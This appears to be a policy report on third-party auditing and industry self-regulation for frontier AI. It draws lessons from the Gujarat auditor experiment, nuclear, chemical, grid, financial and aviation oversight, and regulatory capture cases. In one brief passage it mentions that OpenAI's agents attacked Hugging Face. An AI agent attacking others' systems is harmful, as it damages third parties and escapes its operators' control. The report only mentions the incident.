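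Economists tested this idea on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required many industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, but the plants chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

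The new system made four changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (fine solid particles in smoke), but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

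The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the pollution limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the state regulator.

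This is strong evidence that the way companies choose and pay auditors can corrupt an audit. But the researchers made the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how well random assignment would work alone.

Anthropic's June framework resembles the Gujarat reform more closely than its later draft bill or its current practice does.

| Feature | Gujarat experiment | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic's practice in autumn 2026 |
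|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | Government, at random, as one option | Apparently the laboratory, from registered evaluators | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Central pool | Government or a common industry fund, as options | Laboratories may pay | Anthropic pays at least one evaluator |
| Check on the auditor's work | Independent repeat measurements | Government ratings | Registration with the Commerce Department | METR publishes its own results |
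| Reward for accuracy | Extra pay in the second year | Random assignment among the best-rated evaluators | Payment may not depend on the result | None announced |

The bill's ban on payment by results would stop a laboratory from offering a bonus for a favourable report. But it would not stop the laboratory from hiring a different evaluator next time, so an evaluator who wanted to keep the work would still have a reason to be lenient.

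Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, one of its evaluators, for the work, although Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude, so it could lose that business as well as its audit fee.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent and says they should not own shares in the company they check. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the arrangement will provide meaningful oversight. METR's freedom to publish is an advantage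 over FARO's confidential audits, but Anthropic can still decide who gets access.

Random assignment would be harder to arrange for frontier AI than for factories. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, but there are only a few frontier developers and few organisations that can test their models. With three qualified evaluators, each would have a one-in-three chance of being assigned any given developer, and its staff might not want to offend a likely future customer or employer. A developer could also hire away the evaluator's staff.

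AI evaluators also have no legal limit to measure against, as there is for smoke. Two honest teams could disagree about whether a model could help to make a virus because they used different prompts or had different amounts of time. A government could instead check evaluators by giving them a test model with a known fault and seeing whether they report it.

Honest audits of the Gujarat plants reduced pollution partly because the state regulator could punish the worst offenders. Equally honest audits might achieve much less if the auditors reported confidentially to an industry body that could not fine anyone.

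Beier and MacCarthy report that Illinois, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, has passed the first law requiring annual third-party audits of large AI models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the people their products affect. For example, a weak audit could give a company a certificate to show a court without making its model safer.

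### Design features that limit capture

Nguyen and colleagues would separate three jobs that an industry body might combine: defining what counts as safe, building the testing tools and running the tests. AI companies could help pay for the tools but not for the definitions. Organisations with a record of serving the public interest would run the tests. SAFA, by contrast, would write standards, accredit auditors and perhaps test models, so whoever controlled its board could influence every stage.

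Agreements lasting several years would also combine testers' funding and access, so a company could not punish them for a bad report by cutting off their money or refusing to share its next model. The agreements would cover models that the company uses only internally, which matters if companies increasingly keep their strongest models for themselves.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that public safety claims still depend on tests by the companies themselves or by contractors they select. It proposes a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. Such a clearinghouse could pool the companies' fees and assign the work, as the Gujarat researchers did.

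Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules and a career path for evaluators to counter the temptation of well-paid industry jobs. They suggest offering students scholarships in return for public service, as US intelligence agencies do. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they had tested would strengthen the rules, but it might also put off good candidates.

Publishing everything would make capture easier to detect, but some test results could help an attacker. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an attractive target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the laboratory, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Officials would have to define these levels in advance, or the classified category would tend to grow. FARO's plan to keep every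 final audit report confidential would withhold much more than security requires.

Neutral funding may be the hardest of these features to obtain. A hostile Congress could take away taxpayer funding, and charitable funding may not be neutral because some people who pay for AI safety work also own shares in Anthropic. A compulsory levy on every large developer would be more secure, provided the law set the amount and the companies had no say in how the body spent it. New York already charges large developers for the running costs of its new AI office in this way.

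## Did self-regulation make other industries safer?

Self-regulation has made some industries safer, mainly where a government agency could punish firms that ignored it. The best-known success is American nuclear power after 1979, although it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the industry's own inspectors. The chemical industry's programme seems to have prevented accidents but did not reduce pollution. Voluntary rules for the power grid and peer review among auditors both failed so visibly that Congress replaced them with compulsory oversight.

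Google cites FINRA and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) as precedents for FARO. SAFA's founders plan to start without government oversight, as the chemical industry did.

### Chemicals: fewer accidents but no less pollution

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

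The six codes of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for cutting pollution. Companies graded their own progress. A board member of the industry association that ran the programme called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the first decade the association never expelled a company for falling short.

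King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used mandatory emissions reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Companies that joined were dirtier than their peers to begin with and then improved more slowly than non-members, though the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could report real cuts that the programme had not caused.

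*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways companies could take advantage of the programme. A poor performer can join to hide among better companies, a member can adopt the code on paper without doing the work, and a company that stays out can still benefit from the industry's improved reputation.

Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies choose whether to join. If the companies that struggle most to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look less effective than it is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) corrects for this by using factors that made a company more likely to join but should not have affected the plant being studied. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade a company to join without changing anything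 at its plant in Louisiana.

Their data covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to about four years of lost progress. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper, reported no change on average and an increase of 7 to 9% in only some tests. The evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

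The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents, or about 15% from the same baseline. Even the smaller effect would save $180 million a year. Companies may have worked harder to prevent accidents because an explosion damages their own property and makes the news, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on other people.

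The industry later tightened the programme, replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents either.

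Certification may have had a small effect that both studies missed, but the results are still a reason for caution about plans that rely on accredited auditors, as SAFA's does. A company can follow every procedure in its management system and pollute as much as before, just as a developer could pass FARO's "procedural" audit with an unsafe model.

### Nuclear power: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

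In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the utilities that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The title of Rees's classic account of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes their incentive. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every plant, so each utility's future depended on the worst-run plant.

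The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Every two years, a team of about 20 people, some permanent INPO staff and the rest on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks inspecting each site. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a closed room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately, and a 5 would trigger a shutdown.

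The grades also affected utilities' insurance costs, because the industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged well-rated plants lower premiums. The insurer would probably have withdrawn cover from a utility that left INPO. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) said that the institute could suspend an uncooperative member but had never needed to.

Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984. They wrote letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the plant kept running for more than two years. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, confirmed that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room (Murley, 1988, *Briefing of Maryland Congressional Delegation Regarding the Peach Bottom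 Atomic Power Station*). The NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

INPO helped decide what happened next. In January 1988 its president described "serious" performance problems in a letter that the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded to the NRC. Austin (1988), writing for the company, thought the letter raised "no new substantive issues". INPO convened an industry panel, which condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. INPO had found the problems early, but the company dealt with them only because the NRC had the power to close the plant.

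Nuclear plants improved over the following decades. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power. By 2007 most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and the median plant produced more than 91% of what it could have at full power. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen by a factor of seven.

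These figures come from INPO, and they do not show what would have happened without it. Every utility joined at about the same time, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC had also become stricter after Three Mile Island. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied another possible cause. Regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies, which could keep the profit from producing more electricity. Safety and output both improved at these reactors after the sales. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing, so the new owners had a financial reason to run their plants well.

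Hausman found that safety improved further once price regulation ended, so competition does not always work against safety. This also complicates a common explanation of INPO's success. King and Lenox suggest that INPO had an easier task because price regulation limited competition between utilities.

Even this system had dangerous lapses. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid. Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and longtime critic of the industry, writes that only about a quarter of an inch was left. Managers had repeatedly put off cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped them.

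INPO also depends on secrecy, which its members think encourages honesty. It keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, although it notifies the NRC of serious problems. In a letter to the NRC, INPO (1989) objected to the agency's use of performance indicators to compare plants and put pressure on utilities. That pressure may have helped the public, which could not see INPO's grades.

### The power grid: voluntary rules until the blackout

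Electricity companies founded NERC in 1968, after a blackout in the north-eastern United States, to write reliability standards for the grid. They had a strong common interest, because a fault on one company's lines can cut off another's customers. But compliance was voluntary, and NERC could not fine a company that ignored the rules.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio failed after touching overgrown trees, and the failure spread across eight states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of Task Force Recommendations* (2006) estimates that 50 million people lost power and that the blackout cost $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States alone. CBS News reported that the task force linked at least seven violations of NERC's rules to the blackout. The task force also found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier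 outages, so the industry had known about the dangers and had not dealt with them.

The task force put mandatory rules at the top of its 46 recommendations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Congress passed a law providing for such rules in July 2005, and President George W. Bush signed it in August. Under the law, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) would certify one organisation to write and enforce standards, subject to FERC's approval. FERC chose NERC. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed, according to its *FINAL Supporting Statement for RM12-4 Final Rule* (2013).

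Industry volunteers still draft the standards, but a company that breaks one can now face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Power Magazine puts the total penalties under NERC's programme at about $47.8 million by the end of 2016, or roughly $5 million a year for the whole industry. A rule on trimming trees near power lines took effect in June 2007, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Enforcement Explained*. T&D World's *Public Relations* reports about 85 violations of it in the following years and identifies no company that was caught twice. This suggests that the fines changed behaviour, although enforcers may have missed some repeat offences.

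NERC's rules are binding today only because Congress intervened. For more than three decades before that, NERC could not make its members cut back the trees near their power lines.

### Stockbrokers and auditors

Stockbrokers have regulated themselves under government supervision since a 1938 law allowed them to form the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became part of FINRA in 2007. Brokers wanted investors to trust the market, and the NASD could fine brokers or expel them from the business.

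The NASD nevertheless missed a practice that cost investors a lot of money. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found it in price data that the NASD could have checked at any time. Dealers on the Nasdaq market could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks in the study, dealers almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that the NASD had not policed its dealers properly and that they had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better supervision.

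Evidence about FINRA is also mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used its public records to follow all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Seven percent had a record of misconduct, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA publishes these records, which is more than most industry bodies do, but it also left many repeat offenders in the business. Almost all brokers must belong to FINRA, so nobody can say whether a government agency would have done better.

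A purely voluntary scheme for investment banks did worse. In 2004 the SEC let the largest banks join a programme in which they assessed their own risks. The oil spill commission recounts that banks such as Bear Stearns failed to prepare for a fall in house prices, and that the SEC's chairman then ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

From 1977 the large accounting firms reviewed one another's audit work, hoping to avoid government regulation. The profession paid for the board that oversaw these peer reviews, and no major firm ever failed one. In 2000 the profession refused to pay for special reviews, proposed by the board, of whether auditors were financially independent of their clients. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts, which Arthur Andersen had approved. Weeks later Deloitte, another large firm, published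 a peer review that gave Andersen a clean report.

In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can fine or bar them. The SEC appoints its members, and its funding comes from compulsory fees rather than from the auditors. Some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors in, which let researchers compare foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that the auditors it could inspect issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began.

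That is good evidence that outside inspection improved audits, but the new board was itself open to influence. KPMG, one of the largest firms, hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty over this and cheating in its internal training exams.

### Boeing's engineers as inspectors

In aircraft certification, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and delegates some of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation made certification faster for Boeing, which also had a strong interest in building aircraft that did not crash. Flying had become much safer over decades of delegation.

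In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know this. A House of Representatives investigation later cited a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

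The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it lacked information and depended on Boeing to supply it. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and makes it an offence for managers to interfere with them.

### What the successes have in common

The table sets out the main cases.

| Industry | Why firms took part | Harshest penalty | Outcome | What changed it |
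|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Public distrust after Bhopal | Expulsion from the trade association | Fewer accidents, but no less pollution than at non-members | Third-party certification from 2005, with no clear effect |
| Nuclear power | Fear that one accident would close every plant | Loss of insurance, or closure by the NRC | Large improvement with several possible causes | Peach Bottom gave INPO more authority |
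| Power grid | A fault can spread to other companies | None until 2007 | Repeated violations and the 2003 blackout | A 2005 law made standards enforceable |
| Stockbrokers | Investors' trust | Expulsion from the business | Dealers kept trading costs high; many offenders stay | SEC action in 1996 |
| Auditors | To avoid government regulation | Rarely more than a critical report | Clean reviews for every major firm until Enron | A 2002 law created a public board |
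| Aircraft | Faster certification | The FAA can refuse a certificate | Long safe record, then two fatal crashes | A 2020 law tightened FAA control |

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", and most of the cases fit this. Before 2005, NERC's engineers knew the grid well but could not punish anyone. The FAA could have stopped Boeing but did not know enough to do so. In nuclear power, INPO had the knowledge and was in contact with the NRC, which had the power to punish.

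A shared reputation does less to improve safety than one might expect. Concern for theirs brought chemical companies together after Bhopal. But as King and Lenox point out, a trade association can protect its members' reputation by improving the public's opinion of them without improving their conduct.

The number of members matters because each firm in a small group bears a larger share of the damage from an industry-wide disaster. Suppose a precaution costs one firm $10 million and lowers by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would cost the industry $5 billion. The precaution saves the industry $50 million on average. With three equal firms, each saves about $17 million, so any of them would pay for the precaution voluntarily. With 26 equal firms, each saves less than $2 million, so none would pay without pressure from the others, which INPO supplied. The calculation leaves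 out harm to the public, which even a firm that made up the whole industry might ignore.

Having few firms in an industry can also make them lenient when they review one another. Only five large accounting firms remained by the time of the Enron scandal, and each knew that a firm it criticised might later review its work.

Self-regulation also worked better where safety increased profit. A reactor that runs without interruptions is both safer and more profitable. But cutting routine emissions mostly costs a chemical company money, and an auditor who upsets a client may lose the fee.

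### How far the choice of cases limits the lesson

Six industries are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, because they differ in many ways and several explanations fit them equally well. Of the industry-run schemes, only Responsible Care allowed researchers to compare members with similar firms outside it. King and Lenox had data on thousands of facilities, but they describe the scheme as a single case.

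Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. These industries often adopt such codes after a disaster, when stricter laws, frightened managers and new equipment would probably have improved safety anyway. Simple before-and-after comparisons like INPO's therefore make self-regulation look better than it is.

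Relying on famous cases can make self-regulation look worse than it is. Enron and the 2003 blackout are well known because they went wrong, while a technical committee that prevents accidents for 50 years attracts few researchers. Famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how often self-regulation fails, but they are more useful for showing how it fails, because the same weaknesses recur in very different industries.

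### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

Frontier AI has few leading developers, and SAFA would begin with three. By the logic of the example above, each has good reason to prevent a disaster that would hurt them all. But Meta and the Chinese developers of open-weight models could also cause one, and they probably wouldn't join SAFA at the start. INPO, by contrast, included every American nuclear operator from the start.

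The developers only partly share a reputation. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer, Amodei treated it as a reason for the whole industry to slow down, and politicians of both parties now distrust AI companies. But a customer who loses faith in one developer can switch to another within days, so a rival's accident could bring a company new business. That was hardly possible for a nuclear utility, which could sell power only to the homes its lines reached.

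Some AI failures are easy to observe. A cyberattack has victims who may report it, and California and New York require developers to report serious incidents. Problems with models that a company uses only internally are much harder for outsiders to see. Nuclear inspectors could count emergency shutdowns, which were signs of trouble long before a meltdown. Tests for dangerous abilities might provide similar early warnings for AI, but developers do not yet agree on how to run them or what score should cause alarm.

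AI technology is also less settled than nuclear power. The oil spill commission doubted that offshore drillers could copy INPO exactly, because nuclear plants stayed in one place and used a small number of known designs, while drilling companies kept changing their methods and wanted to hide them from competitors. AI developers are more like the drillers, and their methods change faster. The commission still recommended a safety institute for the oil industry, as a supplement to government oversight, and insisted that it be separate from the industry's lobbying group.

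Safety and profit coincide for some risks. Customers want models that follow instructions and do not damage their systems, so developers gain from making models reliable. They gain much less from preventing a stranger from using a model to make a virus, and delaying a release for further testing loses them sales. If Responsible Care is a guide, a voluntary body will do most to prevent the failures that embarrass its members or hurt their customers.

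In Europe, the Commission can order a model off the market. The threat of government action is less predictable in the United States, where officials have improvised with export controls. Such threats may persuade companies to set up a standards body, as the fear of regulation persuaded the auditors, but they are less useful for making one company fix one dangerous model. The NRC could close a plant when its utility ignored INPO, but if a developer ignored SAFA, the obvious agency to turn to would be CAISI, which has no power to stop a release.

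## Did rules backed by incumbents shut out competitors elsewhere?

Some rules that incumbents backed kept competitors out for decades, but others made little difference. A rule that incumbents oppose can also shut out competitors, as happened after Europe's 2018 privacy law. The barriers were highest where officials could reject a newcomer without showing that it would do harm. Critics of the AI companies have cited airlines, credit ratings and European car dealing as warnings, and each comparison is partly right.

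### Airlines: 40 years without a new trunk carrier

In The Alpena News, Erickson uses one of Stigler's examples, the Civil Aeronautics Board, "which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier". He expects a federal approval process based on model size to have a similar effect, because Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not.

He is right about the trunk carriers, the airlines that flew the main long-distance routes. The 1938 law did not forbid new ones, but the board set the barriers so high that it effectively stopped them, according to Yesterday's Airlines' *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*. A new airline needed a certificate that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing airlines could argue at the hearing that it did not. A Senate inquiry led by Edward Kennedy in the 1970s counted 79 applications to start scheduled service between 1950 and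 1974, none of which the board granted.

The Civil Aeronautics Board did admit other kinds of airlines. From the 1940s it licensed local carriers to serve smaller towns. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Limited Air Carrier Certificates* (1961) records hearings on three bills to give a limited certificate to "supplemental" carriers, which mostly flew charters. Newcomers could therefore enter the business, but not the part that the trunk carriers most wanted to keep.

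Passengers paid more on routes where the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) limited competition. The CAB had no power over flights within a single state, so California's airlines had to compete. In 1974, the 338-mile flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $18.75, while the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington, which the CAB regulated, cost $41.67. The regulated airlines did not keep all of the difference as profit. They could not compete on price, so they competed by adding flights, and in the early 1970s about half their seats were empty.

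The evidence of intent is also fairly good, because the airlines' trade association supported the 1938 law and most of the trunk carriers opposed deregulation in the late 1970s. Safety did not depend on the barrier to entry, since the Civil Aeronautics Board had lost its safety role in 1958 and flying continued to get safer after Congress opened the market in 1978.

The CAB decided whether the country needed another airline, but none of the main proposals for AI release rules would let anyone reject a developer because the market already had enough. Erickson's comparison would be much stronger if a standards body could refuse membership or accreditation for reasons unrelated to danger.

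### Credit ratings: three agencies and no published criteria

Gomez's first comparison is with credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In his essay for Cohere, he writes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) designated three agencies in 1975, never published criteria for others to qualify, and still recognised only three 25 years later. The same agencies then gave top grades to subprime mortgage securities and, he writes, "nearly took the global economy down with them".

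The 1975 rule set how much capital stockbrokers had to hold, and it treated a bond as safer if a "nationally recognized" agency had given it a good rating. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's archives, explains that a March 1976 letter identified these agencies as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Other regulators adopted the term, which gave borrowers a strong reason to pay one of the three and little reason to pay anyone else.

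SEC staff decided on new applicants one at a time, by letter. According to the SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007), one factor was whether the main users of ratings nationwide already considered the agency credible. A new agency therefore needed customers to get the status and the status to attract customers. Rating and Investment Information (2002), a rating firm outside the favoured group, urged the SEC to judge the quality of an agency's work instead of its fame. The SEC did not have to publish its criteria until Congress passed a law in 2006.

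Gomez is right about the missing criteria. His count of three agencies is correct for 2000 but leaves out some entrants. The Mercatus Center points out that the SEC designated four more agencies over those 25 years, and that mergers among them and with Fitch brought the number back to three. By 2005, according to the SEC, its staff had recognised nine firms in all.

The rule also did not create the concentration. A 1974 think-tank report estimated that Moody's had already rated about 95% of rated bonds by value around 1970. The historian Richard Sylla therefore considers the SEC's designation a minor detail, while the law professor Frank Partnoy believes it turned the industry into a cartel. Partnoy has some support from research showing that once the SEC recognises an agency, its ratings quickly start to affect companies' borrowing costs. But the big three kept most of the market after the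 SEC opened registration. The GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, noted that a new agency may need years to build a reputation and that many private contracts name specific agencies.

Gomez gives no evidence that the agencies asked for the rule. According to the archival history, it came from SEC officials, some of whom privately doubted the ratings and would have preferred to use market prices. The agencies profited because the rule kept out competitors, but the SEC seems to have created it for its own convenience.

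A lack of competition did not necessarily cause the failures of 2008. In the early 1970s, credit rating agencies had begun to charge the companies whose bonds they rated instead of the investors who used the ratings, so a company could take its business to the agency that rated it most generously. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn tested the effect of competition in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), using Fitch's growth in the market for rating corporate bonds. Where Fitch gained a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave more generous ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

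This evidence comes from corporate bonds rather than mortgage securities, so it does not settle what went wrong in 2008. But it suggests that admitting more agencies without changing who paid them could have made the ratings worse. So the comparison is a better argument against letting AI developers choose and pay their evaluators than against having few evaluators.

### European cars: an exemption that the industry bent

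Gomez's second comparison is with an exemption from European competition law that took effect in 1985. He writes that carmakers lobbied for it by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed to control who sold and serviced them.

The exemption let a manufacturer choose its dealers, give each one a territory, stop them from selling rival brands and forbid them to supply independent resellers. The European Commission's *Report on the evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 1475/95* (2000) traces the exemption to the Commission's reviews of individual dealer contracts. In 1974 the Commission had approved a modified version of BMW's contracts, partly because it accepted that cars were complex and needed expert maintenance. It hoped other manufacturers would copy that version, but they kept submitting their own contracts for approval, so the Commission decided to write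 one rule for all of them.

Ramírez Pérez's *Embedding the market during times of crisis* uses the carmakers' own archives to trace what happened to that rule. Under the first draft, from 1982, a manufacturer would automatically have lost its exemption if its recommended prices for the same model differed by more than 12% between two countries. The industry lobbied national governments against this clause, and in February 1983 the heads of the big European manufacturers complained to the commissioners in person. By June 1984 the automatic penalty was gone. The Commission kept a power to investigate large price differences, but never enforced the limit.

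Gomez is therefore right that the industry used its influence, but he exaggerates its part in creating the exemption. Although the manufacturers wanted legal certainty, their biggest achievement was getting a consumer protection removed from the Commission's draft. This was corrosive capture, and the evidence is better than in most famous cases because the companies' internal records document the campaign.

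In 1981 a European consumer group found that the same car models cost about 45% less before tax in Denmark than in Britain. A Commission study estimated that free imports from Belgium would cut the car companies' British revenue by £1.3 billion, including £590 million for Ford. But cross-border purchases never became common. Verboven (2007), in *Efficiency enhancing or anti-competitive vertical restraints?*, puts them at 2% of the market at most.

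Part of this exclusion was illegal even under the exemption, which did not allow manufacturers to stop dealers from selling to foreign consumers. In 1998 the Commission fined Volkswagen €102 million, later reduced to €90 million, for restricting exports from Italy. The company had threatened to end the contracts of 50 dealers who sold to foreigners.

Rival manufacturers fared better than independent resellers. Korean carmakers raised their European market share from 0.1% in 1990 to 2.7% in 1998, although they might have grown faster if existing dealers had been free to stock their cars. Verboven knows of no direct evidence that exclusive dealing shut out new manufacturers. He attributes much of the price difference to local distribution costs, and cites research suggesting that more uniform prices would have helped British buyers largely at the expense of other Europeans.

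The Commission's evaluation in 2000 concluded that consumers were not getting a fair share of the benefits, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2000). In 2002 it tightened the rules despite heavy lobbying by car companies, according to IMD's *Note on the European car retailing and servicing industry*. The special treatment of new-car sales ended in 2013.

The car exemption is only loosely applicable as a warning about release rules, because it governed a manufacturer's own dealers. A closer equivalent would be a law that let AI developers decide who could host, adapt or resell their models.

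### Cotton dust: did the regulated firms gain?

In the 1970s many American textile workers had brown lung, a disease caused by breathing cotton dust. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a strict dust limit in 1978, and mills had to buy new equipment to meet it.

The economists Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick argued in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982) that modern textile mills might profit from a rule that drove up the price of cloth by raising costs much more at old mills, some of which might close.

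Maloney and McCormick tested the idea using share prices, which reflect what investors expect companies to earn. Textile companies' shares did unusually well around the government's moves toward a dust limit. They found a similar gain for owners of metal smelters after a 1973 Supreme Court decision that protected areas with clean air. The decision made it harder to build new smelters but left existing ones running.

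The textile result has not held up well. In 1986 John Hughes, Wesley Magat and William Ricks examined share prices over a longer series of events in the cotton dust limit's history and found no such gain. Share prices are also a noisy measure, because other news can move them in the same week and investors may have already expected the announcement.

The industry did not act as if it expected to profit from the dust limit. Its trade association challenged the limit in the Supreme Court and lost in 1981. Individual companies with modern mills may still have been content to see their association lose. Workers benefited whichever study is right, since brown lung became rare in American mills over the following decades.

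### Tobacco: the market leader asks for regulation

Philip Morris, which sold about half of all American cigarettes, spent years supporting federal regulation of tobacco. Its smaller rivals Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill, which critics called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's best-selling brand. The bill became law in June 2009.

The law had several features that could protect a market leader. It restricted advertising, which newcomers need more than famous brands do. Products already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market, but new ones needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA would also take over a role that courts and state governments had partly filled, which was likely to make the company's future more predictable.

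Philip Morris's internal documents suggest that it wanted more from regulation than a barrier to competitors. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the documents in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005) and concluded that the company also hoped to repair its public image, appear responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. A company can therefore seek regulation for selfish reasons that have little to do with its competitors.

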